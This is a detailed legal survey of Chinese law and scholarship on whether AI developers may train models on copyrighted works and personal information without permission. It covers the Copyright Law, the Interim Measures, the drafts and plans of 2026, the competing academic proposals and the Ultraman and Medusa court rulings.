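# Chinese legal scholarship on copyright and personal information in AI training data

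## The Chinese rules that apply to training data

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Companies that build it train their models on very large collections of material, much of it copyrighted and some of it about identifiable people. No Chinese statute explicitly states whether they may do so without permission or payment, and Chinese legal scholars disagree on the answer.

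Three instruments matter most in mainland China. The Copyright Law, last amended in 2020 with effect from June 2021, protects authors and other copyright owners. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, protects the people the data is about. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven ministries and agencies issued in July 2023, set duties for AI companies on both copyright and personal information.

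### From crawling to output

A developer first collects works, often with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads their contents. It stores the material on its own servers, removes duplicates and junk, and splits the rest into small units. During training, a computer runs these units through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. The finished model consists of these parameters and is separate from the dataset, which the developer may keep or delete. Users then type requests, and the model produces output.

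Collecting and storing works are the easiest steps to classify. In *AI训练碰上版权保护，这账该怎么算*, a commentary for the *Procuratorate Daily*, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, Lu Qing (2026) writes that crawling works in bulk and storing them on a server is legally reproduction, and that it infringes copyright unless a statutory exception applies. Training itself is more contentious because a work cannot be read directly from a model's parameters, and some scholars argue that extracting patterns from a work is not a use of it under copyright law. If a model's output is very close to a work in its training data, the owner may rely on the right to adapt the work or put it online, as well as the right to copy it. Even if the output does not infringe, the developer may still face a claim over the copies on its servers.

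### The reproduction right and fair use

Article 10 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Copyright Law of China (2020)* lists the owner's exclusive rights, including the reproduction right, which is the right to make one or more copies of a work by printing, photocopying, recording, digitising or similar means. The definition sets no condition on purpose or audience, so on its face it covers a copy that only a machine will process. The last item on the list gives owners "other rights" that they ought to enjoy, which an owner can try to rely on if the named rights do not fit.

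The exceptions are much narrower. Article 24 lists twelve specific cases in which someone may use a work without permission or payment, and a thirteenth item covers other cases that "laws and administrative regulations" provide for. Chinese lawyers call this *heli shiyong*, usually translated as "fair use", but the American doctrine of that name lets a judge weigh several factors and excuse a use that no legislator foresaw.

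None of the twelve exceptions fits commercial model training well. Individuals may use published works for personal study, research or appreciation, but this does not cover a company. Writers may quote a work to comment on it or explain a point, but this assumes that the quotation appears in a new work. The exception for classroom teaching and scientific research allows a small number of copies for teachers or researchers, who may not publish them, and a crawl of millions of pages is hard to call a small number. Libraries and museums may copy items in their own collections, but only for display or preservation. Scholars have proposed generous readings of some of these exceptions, and have also proposed new ones, but a developer who relied on the present wording would be taking a risk. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026), practitioners writing in *Intellectual Property 2026*, find no clear general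 exception for text and data mining (copying works to analyse them by computer) and warn against assuming that training is exempt.

The opening words of Article 24 also require that a use fitting one of the listed cases neither affect the normal use of the work nor unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. These two conditions and the requirement of a special case, which the list supplies, make up the three-step test found in international copyright treaties. Article 21 of the State Council's *中华人民共和国著作权法实施条例* (2002), the Implementing Regulations of the Copyright Law, already contained the two conditions, and the 2020 amendment added them to the statute itself. Whether AI training meets them depends largely on what counts as normal use. If selling licences for AI training is already a normal way to exploit a work, a developer who trains on it without paying competes directly with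 the owner's business.

Article 24 also requires users to name the author and the title, but Article 19 of the Implementing Regulations excuses them where the manner of use makes naming impossible. Without this exception, the requirement would seem to rule out a dataset of millions of works.

The thirteenth item of Article 24 lets laws and administrative regulations add exceptions. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations. The item does not mention departmental rules, which ministries issue and which rank lower. The State Council could therefore create an exception for training by adding an article to the Implementing Regulations, without amending the Copyright Law, though the exception would still have to meet the conditions on normal use and harm. It has created an exception by regulation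 before. Article 17 of the Computer Software Protection Regulations lets people install and run software, without permission or payment, to study the ideas behind it. The ministries that issued the Interim Measures cannot create an exception under Article 24, even by writing into the Measures that training is fair use.

### Article 7 of the Interim Measures

Article 7 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists duties that apply to both pre-training, in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and the later training that refines it. The measures have been in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a stricter draft in April 2023, and the changes between the two texts show where the ministries relaxed their requirements.

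The Measures require providers to use data and foundation models that have "lawful sources", but do not define the term. Because the rule covers models, it also applies to a company that collected no data itself and only refined another firm's model. Lu takes the phrase to exclude pirated copies, and few would disagree, but its meaning is much less clear for a web page that anyone may read for free and nobody has licensed for training. The April draft had made providers responsible for the legality of their training data's sources, which reads more like a guarantee.

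Providers must not infringe intellectual property rights that others lawfully enjoy. The draft had required training data to contain no content that infringes intellectual property, so a single pirated novel among billions of documents would have put the whole dataset in breach, no matter who pirated it. Under the final text, someone has to establish that the provider itself infringed a right, which depends on Articles 10 and 24 of the Copyright Law.

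A provider may use personal information only with the consent of the person concerned or in "other situations provided by laws and administrative regulations", mainly those covered by the other legal bases in the PIPL. The ministries kept the substance of the draft on this point but relaxed the duty on data quality. The draft had required providers to be able to ensure that their data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no one could honestly promise for data crawled from the web. The final text requires effective measures to improve the data in those respects. The last item refers providers to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the PIPL and the requirements of the regulators.

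The penalties also became milder. According to Conventus Law (2023), the draft set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan where a provider refused to correct a breach or the breach was serious. The ministries deleted the fine, and Article 21 now refers regulators to the penalties in existing laws.

The Interim Measures apply only to those who offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, so a laboratory can train a model for its own experiments without complying with Article 7. The laboratory must still comply with the Copyright Law and the PIPL, and if it copies books on a large scale, it has no stronger fair-use defence than a company that offers a public chatbot.

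The exemption also looks temporary for any model that is later released to the public. Article 7 applies to a provider's pre-training, which nearly always happens before release, so the duty would have little content if it excluded work done before then. The better reading is that a developer who releases a model to the public must then be able to account for the data behind it. Conventus Law notes that the meaning of "the public" is also uncertain, which leaves it unclear how the rules treat services with a restricted group of users. In *人工智能训练数据版权侵权风险规制*, Ma Yide and Wang Ting (2025) compare the Chinese rules with European Union law and criticise the Chinese rules for covering a narrow range of AI technologies and activities and for leaving the limits of compliance vague.

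On copyright, Article 7 adds little of substance to what the law already required. Providers must not infringe rights "lawfully enjoyed" by others, but they already had that duty, and the Copyright Law still determines what counts as infringement. The ministries could not easily have gone further, because China's Legislation Law bars departmental rules from adding to anyone's duties without a basis in a law or a State Council instrument.

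The Measures have still changed a provider's practical position. Before them, a copyright owner who suspected a developer of copying generally had to sue and prove it, although the evidence was on the developer's servers. Article 19 now requires providers to explain the sources of their training data if regulators ask during an inspection. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) identifies the Cyberspace Administration as the body authorized to enforce the requirement that training data be legitimate. Where existing laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue warnings or order corrections, and they can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to comply or the case is serious. For a company that depends on its chatbot for income, suspension would be worse than the fine that the ministries deleted. Copyright owners benefit only indirectly, because the explanation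 goes to the regulator, which must keep trade secrets confidential. No article of the Measures entitles an author to learn whether a book was in the dataset.

### The drafts and plans of 2026

Chinese authorities produced several documents in 2026 that might have settled the copyright question. None has done so yet.

The Implementing Regulations were the obvious place for an exception for AI training. The *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026), the year's national work plan for intellectual property, called for faster revision of the Regulations and assigned the work to the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, which houses the National Copyright Administration, and to the Ministry of Justice. On 13 July the National Copyright Administration (2026) opened a revised draft to public comment until 12 August. The draft would expand the Regulations from 38 articles to 49. Xu's *Putting the 2020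 Copyright Law into Practice* (2026) reports that the draft does not mention AI. The main changes described in China IP Law Update's *China’s National Copyright Administration Releases Draft Amendments to Copyright Law Implementing Regulations* (2026) include a wider definition of audiovisual works, a presumption that the person named on a work owns it, and four new articles on copy protection and rights information, but no exception for training or data mining.

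The new draft Article 44 would let people who qualify under Article 24 of the Copyright Law, and who cannot access a work any other way, ask the owner for the means to bypass a technical barrier such as copy protection. Developers gain nothing from this now because Article 24 does not list training. If the State Council added training, developers could use draft Article 44 to argue for access to material that owners have technically locked.

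Xu thinks AI was left out deliberately because courts are still working out the law case by case, the Supreme People's Court has begun drafting guidance on AI disputes, and fixed rules would be premature. This is plausible but an inference. In its notice, the Administration gives other reasons for the revision: carrying out the 2020 amendment, staying in line with treaties and meeting new needs in copyright administration.

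On 7 September the same Administration released its copyright plan for 2026–2030, and reports about it conflict. China Daily's *China unveils copyright plan for 2026-30* (2026) called "a fair-use system for AI training data" a key component of the plan, and CADE's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules* (2026) contains the same claim. If the plan does propose such a system, the regulator has taken a side in the scholars' dispute.

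The fullest Chinese report, Huang and Li's *国家版权局：“十五五”将研究起草生成式人工智能版权规则* (2026), does not support the claim. It describes the plan's project for revising copyright legislation and gives the relevant task as to "research and draft" copyright rules for generative AI. Lu gives the same wording, and neither report says the plan proposes fair use. Two summaries titled *国家版权局印发《版权工作“十五五”规划》*, by Yang (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua and in Legal Daily (2026), don't mention fair use either, but they are so brief that the omission proves little. MLex's *China's latest copyright strategy calls for rules on training data, generative AI* (2026) does list training data among the plan's priorities, so the plan may contain a line on the subject that the Chinese reporters left out.

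The phrase probably comes from the national *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which sets policy for the whole economy and promises to establish a system for the *heli shiyong* of AI training data. Copyright lawyers use that term for fair use, but in ordinary Chinese it means "reasonable use", and the Chinese text of the statute, *中华人民共和国著作权法* (2020), places the fair-use exceptions under the heading "limits on rights". The promise appears in a section on data resources, immediately after a promise to build high-quality datasets for energy, transport, health, finance and other sectors, and the plan deals with intellectual property elsewhere. MLex's *China moves to set rules for AI training-data use* translates the phrase as "proper use". China Daily may have taken it from the national plan, or the Copyright Administration may have repeated it in its own plan. The claim that the copyright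 plan proposes a fair-use exception is unconfirmed.

A plan gives developers no defence in court. The form of the promised rules matters more. Huang and Li report that the project covers State Council regulations, including the Implementing Regulations and the Computer Software Protection Regulations, and the Administration's own departmental rules, but they do not place the AI rules in either group. If the Administration issues the AI rules alone, they can explain how existing law applies to training but cannot add a permitted use to Article 24.

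The newest text comes from the National Data Administration, which is outside the copyright system and promotes the use of data as an economic resource. On 26 November it published draft opinions on data rules for AI, with comments due by 6 December. Jiemian News's *国家数据局：推动数据产权制度在人工智能用数领域运用* (2026) reproduces them in full. The opinions rely on a division of data rights into the rights to hold, use and operate data. Whoever has the right to use data may train on it, and whoever has the right to operate it may supply it to others for training. If a data contract does not specify a purpose, the buyer may train on the data.

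The draft makes those permissions subject to existing law and the lawful rights of others, and its closing point lists copyright among the interests to protect. A company that buys a dataset containing other people's novels would get clear terms with the seller but no permission from the novelists. Because the text is a set of policy opinions, it could not create an exception under Article 24 even in final form.

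The draft encourages AI companies to obtain high-quality data in exchange for money, other data or access to models, and suggests free AI tools as one way to compensate creators. A provider that took reasonable steps to keep its output from infringing could cite them as grounds for reduced liability or none. A buyer could use an official certificate registering rights in the data as evidence that it took proper care. If a company discovers after training that some of its data did not comply with the rules, it could keep its rights in the finished model after meeting its legal liability, so far as the law allows. Rights owners would probably object most to this last provision, because the threat of a company losing its model gives them far more bargaining power than a claim for the missing licence fees.

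## The case for training without permission

Scholars who want developers to be free to train on copyrighted works disagree about what would make it lawful. Some argue that copyright doesn't cover the copying, so developers need no exception. Others accept that copyright covers it and ask the courts to excuse it as fair use. Most think that only the legislature or the State Council can create an exception, and several have drafted one. Lou (2025), in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*, rightly complains that much of this literature designs ideal rules and pays too little attention to Chinese judgments, although there were very few to study.

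### Non-work use

An exception matters only if the owner's exclusive right covers the act. The theory of non-work use (*fei zuopinxing shiyong*) holds that some copying by machines falls outside that right because the machine does not use the work as a work. Li An's *Copyright Rules for Machine Learning* (2023) develops the theory from the history of earlier technologies.

In 1996, a draft article of the WIPO Copyright Treaty treated even temporary copies as reproduction but allowed exceptions for some. Denmark, Sweden and Norway objected that the brief copies a computer makes to display a page were not reproduction at all, and the negotiators dropped the article. Li An concludes that copying in the technical sense is not always copying in the legal sense. Similarly, under Chinese trade mark law, a trader who uses a registered word in its ordinary descriptive meaning does not use it as a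 trade mark, so the use does not infringe and needs no exception.

On this view, copyright protects the creation and spread of expression, and should cover only uses that exploit that expression. Li An gives the example of a developer who collected about 500,000 news photographs, extracted 44,773 images of faces and trained a recognition system on them. The system learned facts about faces and produced nothing for anyone to read or enjoy. Li An would impose no liability for such learning, whether or not the developer profits. A start-up would be safer under this rule than under fair use, whose vague terms invite long and unpredictable lawsuits.

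Li An does not exempt the training of text and image generators from copyright, because their output reaches people. The argument draws on the player piano, which read its music from punched paper rolls. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that the rolls did not infringe copyright because people could not read them as music, and Congress changed the law a year later. A rule that excused everything a machine reads would have exempted the rolls even though people heard the music. For generators, Li An makes the rules stricter or looser depending on whose expression the model learns.

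Most generators learn from many people's works. Microsoft's XiaoIce, for instance, learned to paint from the works of 236 artists. Li An would treat this as fair use because statistical training keeps the patterns that recur across many works and discards the rare ones, and nobody owns common patterns. Owners could still opt out, because a model that may seldom replace any one book could replace authors as a group. Li An's proposed clause covers copying and compiling "published works of unspecified authors" to develop a computer system's expressive ability, unless the owner has declared by suitable means that they forbid it. Article 24 already lets owners of current-affairs articles and people who speak at public gatherings refuse in this way. Li An expects owners to use the opt-out to bargain, withdrawing their works together and then licensing them back through a common service.

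A developer who sets out to imitate one author without a licence would be liable. A model built to do this takes what is individual in the author's work and competes directly with the author, and the developer has only a few owners to find and pay. Non-profit research would be fair use. Li An would change "personal" to "private" in the personal-study exception so that it covers companies' non-profit research. Providers would also have to record and publish information about the copyrighted works in their training data, because owners who do not know their work has been used cannot opt out or sue.

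Non-work use is hard to reconcile with the reproduction right, which applies whatever the purpose of the copying. Li An concedes that no article of the Copyright Law expressly requires use "as a work", and would infer the requirement from the statute's aims and from the principle that copyright protects expression but not ideas. The treaty history gives the theory only limited support. The delegates dropped the article on temporary copies, but the final treaty treats digital storage of a work as reproduction, and Li An accepts that training copies are mostly stable and long-lasting. Lin Xiuqin (2021), in *人工智能时代著作权合理使用制度的重塑*, has some sympathy for the theory because the public never sees the copies, but concludes from the same treaty history that developers still need fair use.

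*Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training* (2025) offers a compromise. It treats real-time training, which holds data only briefly, as economically insignificant, and applies a fair-use test when the developer retains the data. The treatment of real-time training would help few developers of large models, because they normally store their datasets.

Liu Xiaochun, a law professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, goes further than Li An, applying the theory of non-work use to generative training as a whole in a 2024 article cited by Ma and Wang. At a January 2024 seminar summarised by China Policy, Liu argued that generators do not directly infringe because they do not usually output direct copies of their training data, though creators may still deserve compensation. This reasoning fails under Li An's scheme, because a text generator learns how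 authors arrange words, and copyright protects that arrangement.

Li An's rule on imitation has two problems. First, copyright does not normally protect a style, and *Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training* rejects theories of "retained style" for confusing ideas with expression. Second, Li An defines imitative learning as training on works almost entirely from one author, but gives as an example Stability AI's image generator, which trained on an enormous collection and imitates a painter when the user types a name. If that counts as imitative learning, most large image models are both lawful and unlawful under the scheme.

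### Fair use by interpretation

Ruan Kaixin and Huang Xinyu (2024), in *生成式人工智能数据训练中的版权问题研究*, want courts to apply four factors from American law without waiting for a new rule: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market. They argue that training serves the public interest and is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose, provided that the resulting model usually generates non-infringing content. If the model often generates infringing content, they consider the training infringing too. An operator would owe no damages for an infringing output if it had taken precautions beforehand and corrected the problem afterwards.

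Under this approach, developers have a reason to control what their models produce, and a court can test the output even when it cannot see the dataset. A July 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests how such a test might work. They asked four Chinese AI services for the original text of chapters from 60 protected literary works. They rated 18.3% of one service's answers and 3.3% of another's as highly similar or identical to the original, and found no such answers from the other two. The researchers interpreted these results as support for fair use.

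All four services would pass a test based only on what a model "usually" does, including the one that gave close copies in nearly a fifth of its answers to these requests. The experiment also measured finished services, which may filter their output, so it cannot show how much text the underlying models had memorised. Timing is a harder problem for Ruan and Huang, because a developer copies the works months before anyone knows what the model will produce, and a better filter installed later could turn an infringing copy into a lawful one.

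Yi Jiming (2024), in *大模型语料训练合理使用问题研究*, also thinks courts can find fair use under the present law, while accepting that some training plainly infringes. Yi argues that fair use analysis has moved beyond the user's purpose and now depends on whether the use actually advances technology and society. A commercially successful model would nearly always pass that test, so passing it shows little about what authors lose. Liu Shuimei (2024), in *Exploring Legal Pathways for Fair Use of Copyright for AI Data Training*, agrees that fair use is the best solution and wants a specific clause in the statute, but objects to importing the American idea of transformative use because of its flaws in theory and practice.

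Article 24 determines whether Chinese judges may do what Ruan, Huang and Yi ask. The best authority in their favour is a set of policy opinions on intellectual property trials, which the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2011, before the article took its present wording. The opinions allowed judges to find fair use after weighing four factors similar to the American ones, but only in special circumstances where innovation and commercial development truly required it, and only if the use neither conflicted with the work's normal use nor caused unreasonable harm. Some courts have since read the exception for quotation broadly.

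The text adopted in 2020 supports the opposite conclusion, because it leaves new cases to laws and administrative regulations. Li An finds that neither the opening words nor the last item can cover training. Lin reads the conditions on normal use and harm as limits on the listed cases that give judges no power to add new ones, and Ma and Wang write that judges have no discretion over new types of fair use. Lou replies that the conditions do not exclude the four factors, since normal use of the work corresponds to the purpose of the use and the owner's lawful interests correspond to the market effect. This shows that a judge may use the factors to apply the conditions, but not that any listed case covers training.

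The wording supports the stricter reading better. A developer could still win before a court willing to follow the 2011 policy, and a Hangzhou court has already reasoned that training may be fair use, but these are weak grounds for spending heavily on a model.

### A new exception

Lin's article appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, and makes one of the broadest cases for changing the law. Lin divides AI creation into the input of works, the hidden stage in which a network forms its rules, and the output. Developers feed in works in bulk and select them at random, nobody reads or enjoys them, and asking each owner for permission would cost far too much. Lin would make the input and hidden stages fair use. If the output is substantially similar to an existing work, the owner could act against the output but not against the earlier copying. Developers would find this rule easier to follow than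 Ruan and Huang's because they would know whether the copying was lawful when they did it.

Lin prefers an open clause on the American model, which sets out the four factors and then gives examples. The alternative is to keep the Chinese list and amend the Implementing Regulations so that use for "AI learning and creation" counts as fair use. Lin also applies the term "fair use" broadly, including to uses the law permits in return for payment, and in a footnote leaves open a paid scheme for the input stage.

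An open clause would give Chinese judges the power they now lack, but China would still be bound by the three-step test in its treaties. Lin admits that training fits that test badly as a World Trade Organization panel read it in 2000, but argues that the panel gave too little weight to the public interest. The panel required exceptions to be narrow and counted potentially important future uses of a work as part of its normal use. *技术中立视角下人工智能模型训练的著作权合理使用* (2024) argues that training can pass the test because models are a basic technical resource with widely shared benefits, and because owners can block crawlers with technical measures. Such measures do not affect copies that developers have already taken or copies on sites the owner does not control.

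Lin's argument rests partly on a forecast that AI will take over much of the work of human authors, who would then deserve less protection. Authors could reply that the models learned from their works, and that the forecast is a reason to pay them more.

Other scholars ask for something narrower. According to MLex's *Chinese scholar calls for clarifying 'fair use' rules for AI training data* (2024), Guan Yuying, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told a forum in Zhejiang that the Copyright Law or its Implementing Regulations should be amended to cover the input of training data. Cao Xinming and Fan Ye (2024), in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究*, would use the last item of Article 24 to add a special exception to the Regulations. They would keep its conditions loose and limit it through the tests of normal use and unreasonable harm. The draft Regulations of July 2026 did not adopt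 this approach.

Ma and Wang propose the most detailed rules, based on the strengths and failings of European Union law. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice for online material. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a detailed summary of their training content. These duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

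Ma and Wang approve of exceptions written for particular techniques, and of the EU's clear position that transparency alone does not make training lawful. They object that the EU spread its exceptions across several legal instruments and that its rules apply to companies abroad, which may have to satisfy conflicting laws. They also fear that disclosure will become a formality, because regulators check whether a provider has published its summary but need not check whether the works in it were lawfully used.

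For China they would put three exceptions in the Implementing Regulations:

- Temporary and incidental copying that the training process requires would not infringe, as long as it does not fix or reuse the work's expression.
- Developers could train on lawfully published works for AI research and development if they do not "substantively replace the original work's market value". This would apply only to work done in China.
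- Companies as well as research bodies could analyse the "non-expressive elements" of works they have lawfully obtained, if they do not substantially reproduce the expression.

The second exception would matter most to builders of large models, because a stored dataset is hardly temporary and a text generator learns from expression. It would also be the easiest for copyright owners to challenge, since they could argue that a work's market value includes what a developer would pay to train on it. None of the three clauses contains an opt-out, although Ma and Wang discuss technical standards for owners who want to reserve their rights.

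They would also let the copyright authority and other ministries issue a "white list" to adjust the conditions of fair use as technology changes. The State Council would have to set the list's limits, because ministries cannot create exceptions of their own.

In return for the exceptions, providers would have to publish lists of the works they used, with titles, owners and purposes. Larger companies would add details such as the proportion of each work used and a channel for complaints. The organisations that collect royalties for authors would check samples of the lists. A provider that disclosed too little would bear the burden of proof in an infringement case. Providers that passed their compliance checks three years in a row would be protected from punitive damages. These rules would give owners much of the evidence they now lack. But the list of titles and owners would seem to require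 developers to name the source of every work, which Ma and Wang themselves say a developer could hardly do for a huge dataset.

Even a complete copyright exception would leave some claims open. Li Mingxuan (2025), in *On Fair Use of Training Data for Large Language Models*, points out that developers also face claims from holders of property interests in data, who are too numerous to license from one by one. Li Mingxuan proposes extending fair use to data, arguing that the market has failed and that training does not usually harm these holders' markets.

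### The academic drafts of an AI law

A separate AI law could also contain the exception, and as a law it would satisfy the last item of Article 24. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared. Two groups of scholars have written their own drafts, which have no legal force.

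A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its Model AI Law in August 2023. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported a second version the following April with more on intellectual property. Article 10 of the second version calls for a "statutory licensing and/or fair use system" suited to AI development. The words "and/or" leave open whether authors should be paid, which is the main point in dispute. The article instructs the state to make a rule but sets no conditions for developers to meet, and a developer could not rely on the article in court until the state made that rule.

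A group around Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, released its draft in March 2024, which CSET translated into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). The training clause, also numbered Article 24, would work without further legislation. Training on copyrighted data would be fair use if it served a "different purpose or function" from the original, did not affect normal use and did not unreasonably harm the owner. The first condition would bring the American idea of transformative use into Chinese law, a step Liu Shuimei opposes. Nearly all training would meet that condition, so most disputes would be about the other two.

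Zhang Linghan argued for such a rule at the January 2024 seminar. Zhang said that Chinese developers were behind the leading American companies and short of good data, that only about 4% of the text in a typical training collection was in Chinese, and that further restrictions would make the shortage worse. Zhang also said that policymakers should find ways to reimburse creators. Fair use requires no payment, so under this draft the money would have to come from another scheme.

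The two drafts differ in a similar way outside copyright. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the Academy's model law as centralised and precautionary, and the draft from Zhang Linghan's group as more flexible, with tiers of regulation.

A 2025 update to one academic proposal singles out open-source foundation models, which are general models that anyone may download and adapt. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* reports that the update would clarify fair use for training these models and strengthen the "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI services for infringement. One reasonable argument for favouring open models is that the public receives the model in exchange for the free use of authors' works. But open models are also the hardest to control after release. A company that runs its own chatbot can filter infringing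 output, while the developer of an open model cannot make everyone who downloads it do the same.

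## The case for permission or payment, and what the courts have said

Chinese AI developers increasingly defend their training as fair use. In July 2026 Hu Kaizhong told a symposium that most AI training in China does not meet the legal standard for fair use. Hu is a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and deputy director of a research centre under the National Copyright Administration, which plans to draft copyright rules for generative AI. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) reports that Hu also urged stronger protection for owners whose works developers use. His speech does not commit the Administration, but it shows that a scholar close to the regulator disputes the developers' view.

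The Supreme People's Court issued an Opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, and members of its research office published a commentary the same day that sets out the arguments for and against free training. An Ranran (2026) summarises the commentary for the business news outlet Yicai in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. Supporters compare training to human learning. They say that it rarely reproduces works, and that developers could not afford to ask so many scattered owners one by one. Opponents answer that generators sometimes do reproduce works, or produce content that competes with them. They add that training varies too much for one rule, and that the present fair-use provisions do not cover it.

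### Judging a model by what it is for

Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin use the comparison with human learning to argue against the developers. Their article, *從技術本位到利益平衡* (2025), criticises scholars who derive fair use from the way neural networks work. Early writing programs such as Tencent's Dreamwriter filled templates with ready-made phrases, while a large model stores statistical patterns drawn from many works. The usual argument is that storing patterns in this way makes the model's use of each work transformative.

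Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin reply that if a machine learns as a person reads, then copying a book for the machine serves the same purpose as copying it for a person. Anyone may read without permission, but making a copy to read requires an exception, which is why Article 24 has one for personal study. They also doubt that a model always keeps only patterns. If a developer trained a model on a single work over and over, its parameters would amount to that work in another format. If the developer used works with nothing in common, nobody could match the parameters to any one of them. Most training falls between these extremes and transforms its material to varying degrees.

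They would have courts decide case by case, weighing these factors:

- **The model's final use.** A model that helps doctors diagnose or judges find cases seldom competes with the works it learned from. One that writes fiction for people to enjoy may well do so.
- **Control of output.** Cleaning the dataset, blocking keywords and resisting attempts to get round the filters all reduce the harm to owners.
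- **The type of work.** Training on news, law or science is more transformative than training on novels or paintings, because users mostly want the facts.
- **The quality of the work.** Developers want professional books for their expression, so using them is less transformative than using shopping reviews.
- **The stage of training.** Pre-training spreads each work's influence thinly, while fine-tuning concentrates on a few.

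Under these factors, a developer who fine-tunes a model on a chosen class of works to produce literature or art probably infringes. Training a general model with effective safeguards against memorisation is probably fair use. So is training a model that produces fiction or art without targeted tuning, if the developer limits close copies. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin criticise the technical argument, but most builders of large models could accept their conclusion.

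Their treatment of factual works is less convincing. In *大模型“吃”了全网的语料* (2026), a report by Wang Nai and Gu Xinyu for the financial newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, a media analyst names medical textbooks, academic journals and legal cases among the scarcest training material. The publishers of such material may have more to sell to AI companies than most novelists. If a company trains a diagnostic model on textbooks for free, the publisher loses a licence fee, even if doctors keep buying the books.

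### Payment without permission

A statutory licence would let developers train on works without permission but require them to pay a set rate. The Copyright Law already has one for extracts in school textbooks. *生成式人工智能训练数据利用作品的法定许可* (2025), an article in the social-science journal of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, proposes another for AI training. According to the article, fair use would spare developers the trouble and cost of getting permission, but copyright owners would bear the loss. The article also argues that under a permission rule, a company with a large enough catalogue could shut out rival developers.

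The article proposes creating the licence in a dedicated AI law and keeping fair use alongside it. That law would have to set the licence's scope, conditions and procedure, a pricing standard and a mechanism for paying owners. Pricing would be difficult because nobody can say how much one novel contributed to a model trained on millions of works, whereas a textbook publisher knows which extracts it printed. A flat rate per word would ignore differences in value, and a share of revenue would yield little if the developer gives the model away.

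Other scholars would leave more control with the copyright owner. Li Qian and Shen Lisu (2026) favour "open licensing" in *数据训练中的版权开放许可规则及其实现路径*. Chinese patent law uses this term for a patent owner's standing offer to license anyone at a stated price.

### What the courts have decided

The discussion of AI training centers on three Chinese cases. All three began with AI-generated pictures that resembled a protected character, and none concerned a developer's pre-training of a large model.

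The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first of these cases on 8 February 2024. A website offered image generation through another company's model, and users who asked for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, received close copies. The court held the website liable for the pictures and awarded 10,000 yuan, but it did not rule on training. As *Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training* explains, the court refused to order the removal of Ultraman images from the training data because the website had not trained the model.

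The Hangzhou Internet Court addressed training on 25 September 2024. The defendant's platform let users upload pictures and train a LoRA, a small add-on that steers an existing image model towards a particular character or style. Users trained and published LoRAs of Ultraman. The court held the platform liable for assisting infringement, awarded 30,000 yuan and ordered it to delete the infringing images and the LoRA. It refused the plaintiff's demand that all related material and data also be deleted.

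The court explained the refusal by treating training as potential fair use. According to Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026), lawyers who compare the three cases in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, the court reasoned that generative training normally analyses earlier works to extract patterns, keeps them only temporarily and does not show them to the public. Such training can be fair use unless evidence shows that the AI aims to use a work's original expression, has affected the work's normal use or unreasonably harms the owner. The owner therefore has to find this evidence, most of which is on the developer's servers.

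The reasoning has limited weight. The first-instance court did not link it to any of the permitted uses listed in Article 24. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024 but expressly declined to comment on fair use, because the owner had appealed only on unfair competition and other claims. The reasoning also fits the facts poorly, and Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin find it hard to see how using a few Ultraman pictures to build a model that generates Ultraman pictures is transformative.

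The Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai was stricter with a user who had captured more than twenty images of Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*, trained two LoRAs on them, and published and sold the models. Li Binxin, Sally Wang and colleagues (2026), of LeanWill Law Firm, date the ruling to 3 November 2025 in their chapter of *Intellectual Property 2026*. Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, report in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that the court found the user had reproduced the character's original expression at several stages, from capturing the images to training and publishing the models. The court did not hold the platform liable.

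MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported that the result survived on appeal, though the appeal court's reasoning was different. According to Cai and Qiu, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court described the reproduction right in its judgment of 29 April 2026 as essentially a right over "re-presenting" a work. The court held that feeding the images into a LoRA infringed that right only once the model generated something substantially similar to them, because only then could other people encounter the work. It added that a LoRA stores a statistical compression of its training images and may not be able to reproduce them.

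No appellate ruling helps developers more than this one, but it protects the model more clearly than the training dataset. The court defined a copy as a fixed form that can directly or indirectly re-present the work. An image file on a server re-presents the work whenever someone opens it, so the definition, taken literally, still covers a stored dataset. The court also described the reproduction right as a right against copying for profit, although Article 10 does not limit it that way.

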